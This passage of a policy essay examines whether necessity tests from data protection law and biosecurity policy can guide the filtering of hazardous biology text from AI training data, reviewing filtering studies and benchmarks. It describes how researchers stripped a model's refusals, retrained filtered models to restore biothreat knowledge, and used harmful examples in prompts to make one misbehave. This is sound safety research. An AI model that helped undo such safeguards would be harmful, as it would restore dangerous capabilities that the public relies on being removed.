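With SVD, withholding 79 percent of a person's data raised the error by a hundredth of a star. This result supports collecting less data, though somewhat less strongly than it appears to. The system still had complete data on most users, and 61 percent of their ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so even a crude guess would usually be close.

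The choice of ratings mattered as well as the number. When SVD used only the ratings of each person's 15 favourite films, its error was 0.999, higher than with a single film chosen at random.

The averages also hid large losses for some individuals. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of data minimization. In the first, the controller finds the smallest amount of data per person that keeps the *average* loss of quality below a threshold. In the second, the loss must stay below the threshold for *every* person, so less data can be cut. Developers who filter scientific text from training data face the same choice, since a small average drop in a model's test scores could hide a severe loss of quality for the few virologists who use it.

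Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turn the legal rule into an optimization problem. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

$$\min_{B} \; \|B\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\theta_B) - J(\theta_{\text{full}}) \le \alpha$$

The dataset can be represented as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each kind of information. *B* has a 1 for each cell the controller keeps, and ‖*B*‖₁ is the number of cells kept. *J* is the model's error on the complete dataset. The controller keeps as few cells as it can, provided that *J* after training on those cells alone is at most α higher than after training on all of them.

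The law leaves open the size of α in the formula. On the strictest reading of "just as effectively", α is zero, and the controller may keep any cell that improves the model at all. The Advocate General's standard in Huber would permit a larger α, as long as the system still performed adequately. We cannot choose between these standards by experiment, because the choice depends on how much usefulness people should give up for protection.

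One of the datasets came from a bank's telemarketing campaign and covered 11,162 customers. With the best algorithm, keeping only 18.75 percent of the training data reduced accuracy by 2 percent, and keeping only 6.25 percent reduced it by 5 percent. Ganesh and colleagues then ran the algorithm five times with different random settings, keeping a quarter of the data each time. The sets it kept overlapped by at most 25.51 percent. The bank evidently needed some data of this kind, but hardly any particular cell was indispensable.

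Almost no document in a pretraining collection is necessary on its own. The approach in data protection law suggests that it is better to ask whether another selection of documents would serve the purpose as well with less risk. If several selections of biology texts would give a model the same useful competence, a developer could be expected to choose the least dangerous.

That would mean measuring the danger directly, because the amount of data does not reliably indicate it. In another test, on images of handwritten digits, Ganesh and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to match a known record to its entry in the reduced dataset. With most algorithms, the attacker still succeeded almost every time when only about 20 percent of the data remained. When the researchers changed the selection rule to also favour removing the most distinctive features, the risk fell by more than half for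 the same loss of accuracy. By analogy, a developer learns little about how much safer its model is by counting the documents it has removed.

Both studies used systems that did one job, had a score for how well they did it, and were small enough to retrain many times. A frontier developer lacks this advantage. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a study of minimization in video surveillance, notes that machine-learning systems typically have no direct, measurable way to verify that data are necessary. This problem is more serious for a model that is supposed to do almost anything.

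### When the purpose is "a general-purpose model"

Suppose a developer says its purpose is to train a general-purpose model. Nearly every document helps such a model predict something, including recipes, court judgments and a stranger's blog about a divorce. Almost any text would then pass the necessity test. The developer could state this purpose honestly, since broad competence is what it sells.

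The usual reply is that the developer has to state its purpose more narrowly. Biega and colleagues point out that "improving user experience" is generally too vague a purpose for the GDPR, and they propose tying the purpose to a measure of performance. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB tells regulators to expect "a certain degree of detail", which may include the type of model, what the developer expects it to do, and whether it is meant for internal use or sale, and for research or commerce. A developer may not know every eventual use, but the EDPB says some of the context should be clear during development. It also says the stages of development may be separate activities, so a developer might have to give one purpose for pretraining and another for mid-training.

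The EDPB then applies the necessity test to the amount of data. Regulators should compare the planned volume of personal data with less intrusive alternatives that are reasonably available and would work "just as effectively". If a model trained without personal data could achieve the purpose, the personal data are not necessary. Safeguards that make people harder to identify can also help a developer pass the test, even if they do not make the data anonymous.

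One of the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) examples of a legitimate interest is developing "a conversational agent to assist users", which describes most chatbots on the market. The EDPB distinguishes an interest, the broad benefit that a controller seeks, from the purpose of a particular activity. But a developer that starts from such a broad interest can easily find a broad purpose to match.

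In guidance it issued in February 2025, the CNIL accepted that a developer who cannot foresee all the uses of a general-purpose system may describe the type of system and illustrate its main possible functions. It added that minimization does not rule out very large training datasets, as long as the developer selects and cleans the data to avoid using personal data it doesn't need. In June 2025, the CNIL published further guidance on legitimate interests, which recommends that developers who collect text from the web decide in advance what to collect, exclude categories of data they do not need, delete any such data they collect anyway, and respect objections signaled by websites.

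The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was more lenient in May 2025. Meta planned to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and the court refused a consumer association's request for an urgent order to stop this. It found that Meta had a legitimate aim and no equally effective, less intrusive way to achieve it, because training undoubtedly requires large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymize in full. In weighing Meta's interests against those of users, the court emphasized that the posts were already public and that users could object or make their posts private.

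The court's reasoning on necessity has a gap. A model's need for a great deal of text does not show that it needs these particular posts, just as SNCF Connect's need to write to its customers did not show that it needed their titles. To show that the posts were necessary, Meta would have had to compare a model trained with them to one trained without them, or with fewer. The court should not be judged too harshly for this, since it was making a preliminary assessment of an urgent application only days before the training began. But the ruling suggests how easily a general need for large amounts of data can be accepted in place of an argument about particular data.

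The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. Regulators have made developers say more about their purposes, but nearly any text can still serve a listed function such as answering questions, summarizing or writing code. Most of the practical limits come from excluding categories of data, requiring safeguards and weighing interests. For hazardous text too, it is probably most useful to judge necessity by category. There is no good way to decide whether a general assistant needs a particular document, but a developer can say which of its stated functions would suffer without detailed methods for making a virus more transmissible.

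### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon relax these rules for AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One of them, Article 88c, would state in the GDPR itself that developers may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for AI. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in February 2026. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they considered the article unnecessary because existing law already allows this in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that they wanted any such article to refer explicitly to the three-step test.

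A draft from the Council of the EU in April 2026 rejected the article, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The position that member states agreed in the Council on 21 October brings it back as Article 88bis.

Commentators disagree about what the new article would do. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says it would make processing for AI automatically lawful and let companies' profits override users' rights. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, says the weighing of interests would remain because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which requires it. KIberblick's reading fits that reference better, and it implies that the necessity requirement would remain too. But noyb has reason to worry about the practical effect, because a regulator applying an article written to permit AI training may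 find it harder to insist that a developer didn't need the data.

The Council's text is stricter about sensitive data, such as information about health. KIberblick explains that training data could contain such information only if the developer did not set out to collect it. A developer that finds it must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep the information out of the model's output and away from third parties. A rule for hazardous knowledge could likewise require developers to remove it where possible and otherwise block answers that would reveal it.

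None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions and the Commission will negotiate the final text.

### Hazardous facts describe no one

The GDPR protects the people whom the data describe. The authors' names and email addresses in a virology paper are personal data. The laboratory method in the same paper usually describes no one, so the GDPR does not address whether a model should learn it, however dangerous the method may be.

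Data protection law also relies on data subjects to enforce it. They can ask what a company holds about them, object to its use and complain to a regulator. Mousse could bring its case because particular customers had to fill in a box on a form. If a model learns a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, everyone is a potential victim, and no one has a better claim than anyone else to demand its removal. A regulator or some other body would have to act for the public without waiting for a complaint.

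Data protection also has a remedy that is mostly unavailable for hazardous knowledge, which is to remove the sensitive details and keep the rest. A hospital can often remove the names from its patient records and keep much of their medical value, because researchers seldom need to know who the patients were. But the part of a dangerous laboratory method that could help an attacker is often the part that a legitimate scientist wants.

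## Has a necessity test been applied to dangerous research before?

For several years, US officials used a written necessity test to decide whether the government should fund gain-of-function research. In this research, scientists give a virus or other microbe a new trait or strengthen an existing one, often to learn which natural changes could start a pandemic. If the altered microbe escaped from the laboratory, it might start one itself.

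In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause affected 21 projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began reviewing such proposals one at a time. HHS includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research.

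### Three reviews in five years

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), usually known as P3CO, applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen is a microbe that has been made more transmissible or virulent and would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Microbes found in nature did not count, however dangerous, and HHS exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

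The agency considering the grant referred such proposals to a group of HHS reviewers, who applied eight criteria. The fourth was a necessity test, which required that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. The third was a form of balancing, in which the reviewers compared the risks with the benefits to society. The reviewers were to recommend against funding any proposal that failed any of the eight criteria.

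The phrase "equally efficacious" matches the strict reading of necessity, which makes it easier for a government to defend a restriction in court. Under P3CO, that reading instead made it easier for a scientist to defend a risky method, because a safer experiment rarely gives quite the same information. The outcome also depended heavily on how the scientist worded the question. "Could this virus evolve to spread through the air?" might be answerable only with a live, altered virus, whereas "Which strains should health agencies watch?" could be studied in other ways.

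By September 2022, HHS had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. Two were bird flu projects that NIH first funded in 2013 and the pause later interrupted. The reviewers approved both in 2018. They found the third acceptable with extra safety measures, which implies that they saw no safer method that was equally good. But NIH funded it after the researchers revised it to use methods that involved no enhanced pathogen. A safer approach evidently existed, though it may have answered a slightly different question or given a less complete answer.

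Three cases are too few to show whether the test worked. GAO criticized HHS for never explaining how likely an outcome had to be before it was "reasonably anticipated", so funding agencies could disagree about which proposals to refer. The reviewers' recommendations did not bind the agencies. GAO also advised HHS to publish more about who the reviewers were and how they applied the criteria. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), HHS had still not acted on this advice in December 2025. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how demanding the "equally efficacious" standard was in practice.

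### From a test to a ban

In May 2024 the U.S. Government announced a broader policy for all federal agencies that fund life sciences research. It kept the necessity test almost word for word, but only for "Category 2", the research that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. For the less dangerous experiments in "Category 1", an agency had to decide only whether the benefits justified the risks. Officials also finally defined "reasonably anticipated", to mean that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood".

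The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to revise or replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH suspended its funding of this research in June.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition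 on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those HHS listed in 2017 as reasons for its reviewers to take "extra care". One entry on the old list covered experiments that disrupt immunity "without clinical or agricultural justification", and the new list omits that qualification. Research that once called for closer scrutiny is now ineligible for funding, even if a scientist shows that no safer method would answer the question.

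The 2026 policy justifies its ban by saying that in some "clear cases" the benefits do not outweigh the risks. In terms of proportionality review, it does the balancing once, for a whole category, and drops the necessity step. Some case-by-case weighing remains, because a footnote to the definition says that a project's contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against its possible harm. A new independent body will also review research that might fall under the ban, to make sure that it does not. The word "necessary" appears as a criterion only in the rules on fast-track review, which an agency can request for research necessary to respond to a declared emergency or critical to national security.

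A categorical rule is attractive when nobody can measure the benefits. GAO found broad consensus that this research can be dangerous, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. Critics think the government has drawn the category too widely. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) as saying that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Segal is arguing from necessity, because he proposes a less restrictive way to reduce the same risk.

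Officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue guidance and the review system is in place.

None of this controls what an AI model learns. The ban does not cover purely computational research, even the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. The policy's powers also come mostly from federal funding, as P3CO's did, and a company that trains a model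 with its own money has no grant for the government to withdraw.

### The bird flu papers

Decisions about publishing research are closer to decisions about training data, because they concern written knowledge rather than the experiment that produced it. The best-known dispute began in 2011. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

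The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. This was milder than suppressing the papers. The government would arrange for scientists and health officials to receive the full versions if they had a legitimate need.

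In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments. In February, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again in late March to consider revised versions and changed its mind, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

The board gave several reasons. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, including that ferrets did not die after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. Most members now thought that the details would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and that the information could help countries with H5N1 outbreaks watch for dangerous changes in the virus. Officials had also not found a workable way to share the full papers with only the right people, partly because of export and freedom of information laws.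 Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods, but the dispute changed how the government chose what to fund. HHS adopted a framework for H5N1 experiments of this type in 2013, and P3CO later replaced it, according to *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a page from ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the P3CO reviews.

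The board's first plan failed largely because its alternative, restricted sharing, was not feasible. Restricted sharing is easier for a developer that keeps its weights closed, since it can already give vetted users access that it denies to others. The developer's decision also has lower stakes. Scientists could not have read the methods in a journal if the board had insisted on removing them, whereas anyone can still read the two papers if a developer leaves them out of its training data. Excluding them from training therefore harms science less, but it also does less to stop a determined attacker.

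### Secret from the start

American law restricts information about nuclear weapons by category. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Information is in this category as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to secrets, and stays there until the government removes it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

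The government may release data if publication would not create an "undue risk" to national defence and security, so the test is about hazard. Officials do not have to show that secrecy is necessary, and researchers cannot have data made public by showing that they need it. Need matters only later, when officials decide which people with security clearance may see the data for their work.

The best-known test of the Act came in 1979, over an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He had no security clearance and relied on published material, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities. He and his editors wanted to show that the government's secrecy protected very little and mainly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

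The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, but said that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The Act did not require him to consider need, but he did, and he could find no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate.

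His conclusion depended on how he described the article's purpose. Citizens can debate disarmament without knowing how a bomb is built, but Morland wanted to prove that an outsider could discover the supposed secret, and he needed the details as evidence.

The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found reports containing sensitive weapons information on the shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's public library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government could constitutionally treat a private citizen's own work as born secret.

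Restricting knowledge by category is easier than applying a necessity test because an official only has to decide what a document is about. It suits nuclear weapons design fairly well, since few people outside governments have a legitimate use for that knowledge. It would do much more damage in virology, which has many legitimate users. The restriction can also become useless when the information is already public. A developer can keep a category out of its own training data without going to court, but training on it may add little to the risk that existing sources already create.

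### Five levels of pathogen data

A recent proposal for biological data is intended to keep the clarity of categories while restricting much less. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) to control the most hazardous data before AI developers can obtain it. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls against harmful uses of AI, such as bioweapons development, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering.

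Each level depends on what an AI model could be expected to learn from the data. Access becomes stricter at each step, and the technical safeguards mostly accumulate:

| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, limits on downloads, alerts for unusual activity |
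| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited users | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use | Work inside a secure research environment, decoy data |
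| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | As for BDL-3, with facial recognition and records of where data came from |

The levels sort data almost entirely by hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues say higher levels have a worse ratio of risk to benefit, but no level's definition mentions a benefit. They make one clear exception for need: they recommend that governments lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing could do the most good.

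Otherwise, the proposal considers need through its access rules. For the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system. They could bring in their own software but take out only results that had passed a check. By default, the system would hold only the variables necessary for a researcher's stated aims. Where feasible, it would offer summaries of genetic sequences instead of the sequences. These rules are very close to data minimization. They also resemble the P3CO test, since the researcher gets a less hazardous form of the data if that form is enough for the work.

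The levels reflect Bloomfield and colleagues' expectation, which may prove wrong, that the most dangerous capabilities will come from functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If larger models can do this reliably, data at the lower levels could be more dangerous than the scheme assumes. Early results from biological models trained without certain viral data support the broader claim that such data matters, but do not show which kinds matter most.

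Bloomfield and colleagues criticize earlier US policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that also troubled GAO, yet they use it to define every level above BDL-0. They recognize that the definitions need more work and want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn them into objective rules that list particular virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would get a decision within a guaranteed time and could appeal to a neutral body. Unlike P3CO, the rules would bind privately funded researchers.

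### From new measurements to old text

A developer could usefully ask questions in the same order as Bloomfield and colleagues. Sorting by hazard first would clear most biology text without argument about need. The developer could then ask the harder question, whether a safer selection would serve the same users, only about the small amount that remained. The 2024 policy worked similarly, requiring only the most dangerous research to pass the alternatives test.

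The proposed controls themselves would be harder to adopt. They apply to newly created data, which can be secured before release, whereas a frontier model learns mostly from text already in circulation. A database of laboratory results is also easier to classify than prose because its subject and format are known.

The P3CO test is hard to apply to training data for a different reason. Its reviewers considered one proposal at a time, from scientists who could state their question and explain why they had chosen their method. Nobody makes such a case for each paper in a training collection, and one paper may help a model answer thousands of questions its author never considered. A developer could ask virologists to justify including a whole body of papers, but it would first have to decide which of the model's functions counted as "the same question".

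Access controls also depend on knowing who will use the data. Under the BDL scheme, officials could approve one scientist's project and refuse another's, because each would use the data separately. If a frontier developer trained its general model on the approved scientist's data, that separation would be lost, because all users would send requests to the same weights. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this in their scheme by barring researchers from taking the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data out of the secure environment.

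## Does filtering text remove hazardous knowledge and spare the rest?

Everyone who uses a general model uses the same weights, so a developer's simplest protection at the training stage is to leave hazardous text out. Proportionality review would test whether this measure is suitable. The later steps of the review depend on how much harmless knowledge is lost along with the hazardous kind.

Researchers can test whether filtering removes hazardous knowledge and spares the rest by training some models on filtered text and others on unfiltered text, then comparing the results. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text as a harmless substitute for hazardous material.

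### How a filter chooses

The forget domain is the subject researchers want to remove, and the retain domain is everything they want the model to keep. Lowering the threshold at which a filter drops a document raises the filter's recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches. It usually lowers the filter's precision, the share of removed documents that were hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues first filtered with a word list, which takes little compute to run on hundreds of millions of documents. To build it, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on biothreat topics, and ended up with 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98 percent of the documents it should have, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged should have been flagged. A classifier trained on about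 198,000 documents could then check the flagged documents and restore some of them. The two stages together added less than 1 percent to the compute needed for training.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, removing 8.42 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in mid-training. The weak filter treated pretraining the same way but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents.

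Chen and colleagues compared filtering methods ranging from a list of dangerous names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to judge each document. They rated most of them by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. A model trained on data filtered with Claude's judgment as a second step did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, although Claude's high F1 suggested that the added step would help remove hazardous knowledge.

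The researchers suspect that their sample documents caused this. They had no labelled examples, so they used a language model to write some, and these may have differed too much from real pretraining text. An inspector could not rely on a filter's accuracy on samples to tell whether it works. Someone would have to train a model on the filtered data and test its knowledge.

### What the tests measure

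These researchers tested proxy knowledge rather than a model's ability to help build a weapon. Proxy knowledge is less dangerous than the knowledge needed to build one, but close enough to it that a model lacking the first probably lacks the second. Chen's team and O'Brien's team both used questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers. The biology part covers topics such as virology, genetic techniques and the history of biological weapons, and the questions are meant to be harmless in themselves.

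A model can score well on WMDP without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They also showed three models the answers without the questions, and the models got between 50 and 55 percent right. They dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868. In a separate version, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, so that it could not compare them.

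Even these precautions may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biothreats to the training data, hoping to confuse the model, but its scores often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the model became familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

WMDP also leaves out most of what an attacker would have to do, such as planning, using tools and working in a laboratory. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology. The model became very good at answering written questions but still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which suggests that these omissions matter. A low WMDP score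 is therefore stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, because their models were too small to show any dangerous capability that a filter could remove. Medicine has many established tests, including medical licensing questions, and biology gave them a neighbouring science in which to look for damage. But medicine is a large field with its own vocabulary, so a filter that can separate it from biology may not be able to separate dangerous virology from the virology that a vaccine laboratory needs.

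### How much knowledge disappears

Anthropic reported that filtering cut harmful knowledge by 33 percent, although the score on the WMDP questions fell only from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues counted only the part of the score above guessing, because a model that knows nothing would still get 25 percent. The share of this knowledge that survived was:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

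The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. This is a fair way to count, but the result is less precise than it looks. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the cut could be from about 25 to 41 percent. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with, since it beat guessing by less than nine points. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized, so outsiders cannot tell how it compares with any released version of Claude.

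The comparison was otherwise careful. The filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples, so dataset size could not explain any drop in the filtered model's performance. At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The table gives the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would score 25 percent. MMLU is a common test of general knowledge that covers 57 subjects.

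| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list in both stages (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list, with classifier added in mid-training (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Word list and classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

By Anthropic's measure, the strong filter removed 42 percent of the knowledge when the model could see the answer options, and all of it when the options were hidden. To check whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model nearly 99,000 practice questions, with biothreat material removed. Both gained about two points on WMDP, so the gap remained.

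These models were weak by the standards of their time. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one scored above 50 percent on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 72 percent. It was trained on far more text, so each fact had more chances to appear in its training data.

### Removing words instead of documents

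Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, which requires a classifier that uses context, because "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software. To label training examples, they used a tool that breaks down a larger model's internal activity into recognizable features, and marked the tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the pretraining text.

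They tried two ways of using the result. One kept medical tokens in the model's context but never trained it to predict them. The other replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so they weren't in the context either.

The second method produced the study's best-known result, a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns were larger in larger models.

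The factor of 7,000 needs some caution because it seems to require extending the trend beyond the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained. Their models spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute. How well a model predicts text is also an indirect measure of what someone could do with it.

But other tests also suggested that filtering removed medical knowledge. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, another AI model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the baseline's. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering affected these answers less.

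Rathi and Radford also varied how much they removed, from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, in models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the models lost less biology knowledge with token filtering than with document filtering. One would expect this if a filter can remove a dangerous sentence from a useful paper and keep the rest.

### With the text in front of it

A model trained on filtered text can still answer questions about hazardous topics when it is given the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues took the summaries of 1,000 papers on biothreat topics and had a language model write a difficult question about each. They then tested their own models with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, although they had never trained on such papers, because they still had enough general biology knowledge and reading ability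 to find the answer.

Many AI systems now search the web, so removing a paper from the training data may achieve little if the model can retrieve it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so in such cases the model adds little danger. That is probably right when the user only needs to find a fact, but it is less convincing when the user cannot understand the paper, because a filtered model could still help explain it.

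The same result could help a developer that keeps its weights closed. The developer could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive papers only when a vetted scientist is using the model. The model would then not need hazardous knowledge in its weights to help with legitimate work.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested tamper resistance by retraining their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text did not restore the biothreat knowledge, which is reassuring for companies that adapt a model for their own use.

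In practice, 10,000 steps is not much, since each attack took about 17 hours on two AI graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text, and note that creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000. But their own attack used published papers, so finding suitable text would be a serious obstacle only for knowledge that is scarce or hard to recognize.

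Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the result itself in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. In much shorter attacks on the same models, they found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse for technical reasons unrelated to the text it was trained on. If they are right, the filtered model still lacked the knowledge when its developer released it, but an attacker might not need long to restore it.

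An independent rerun of the medical experiment also gave less encouraging results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters at the Swiss university EPFL. They used both kinds of filtering as baselines for their own method, which actively trains the model against the unwanted subject. They measured how much medical text each filtered model needed to train on before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, undoing document filtering took 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and undoing token filtering took 230,000.

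In Glarou and Jaggi's study, token filtering was about twice as resistant to being undone as document filtering. The advantage was larger in Rathi and Radford's original study, where the figures for their 1.8-billion-parameter model imply that undoing token replacement took nearly nine times as much text as undoing document removal. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was smaller and they filtered at a different rate.

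The contrast with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack is much greater. This is probably partly because the studies measured different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and common phrases, but this won't help it much with a hard question about a virus. The models and filters also differed. The public would therefore learn very little from a single figure for tamper resistance unless the developer also explained what the attacker had to recover.

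### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has been much less successful against harmful behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful material. They found that it was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than an unfiltered model, and that a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could make it misbehave more easily than the unfiltered one.

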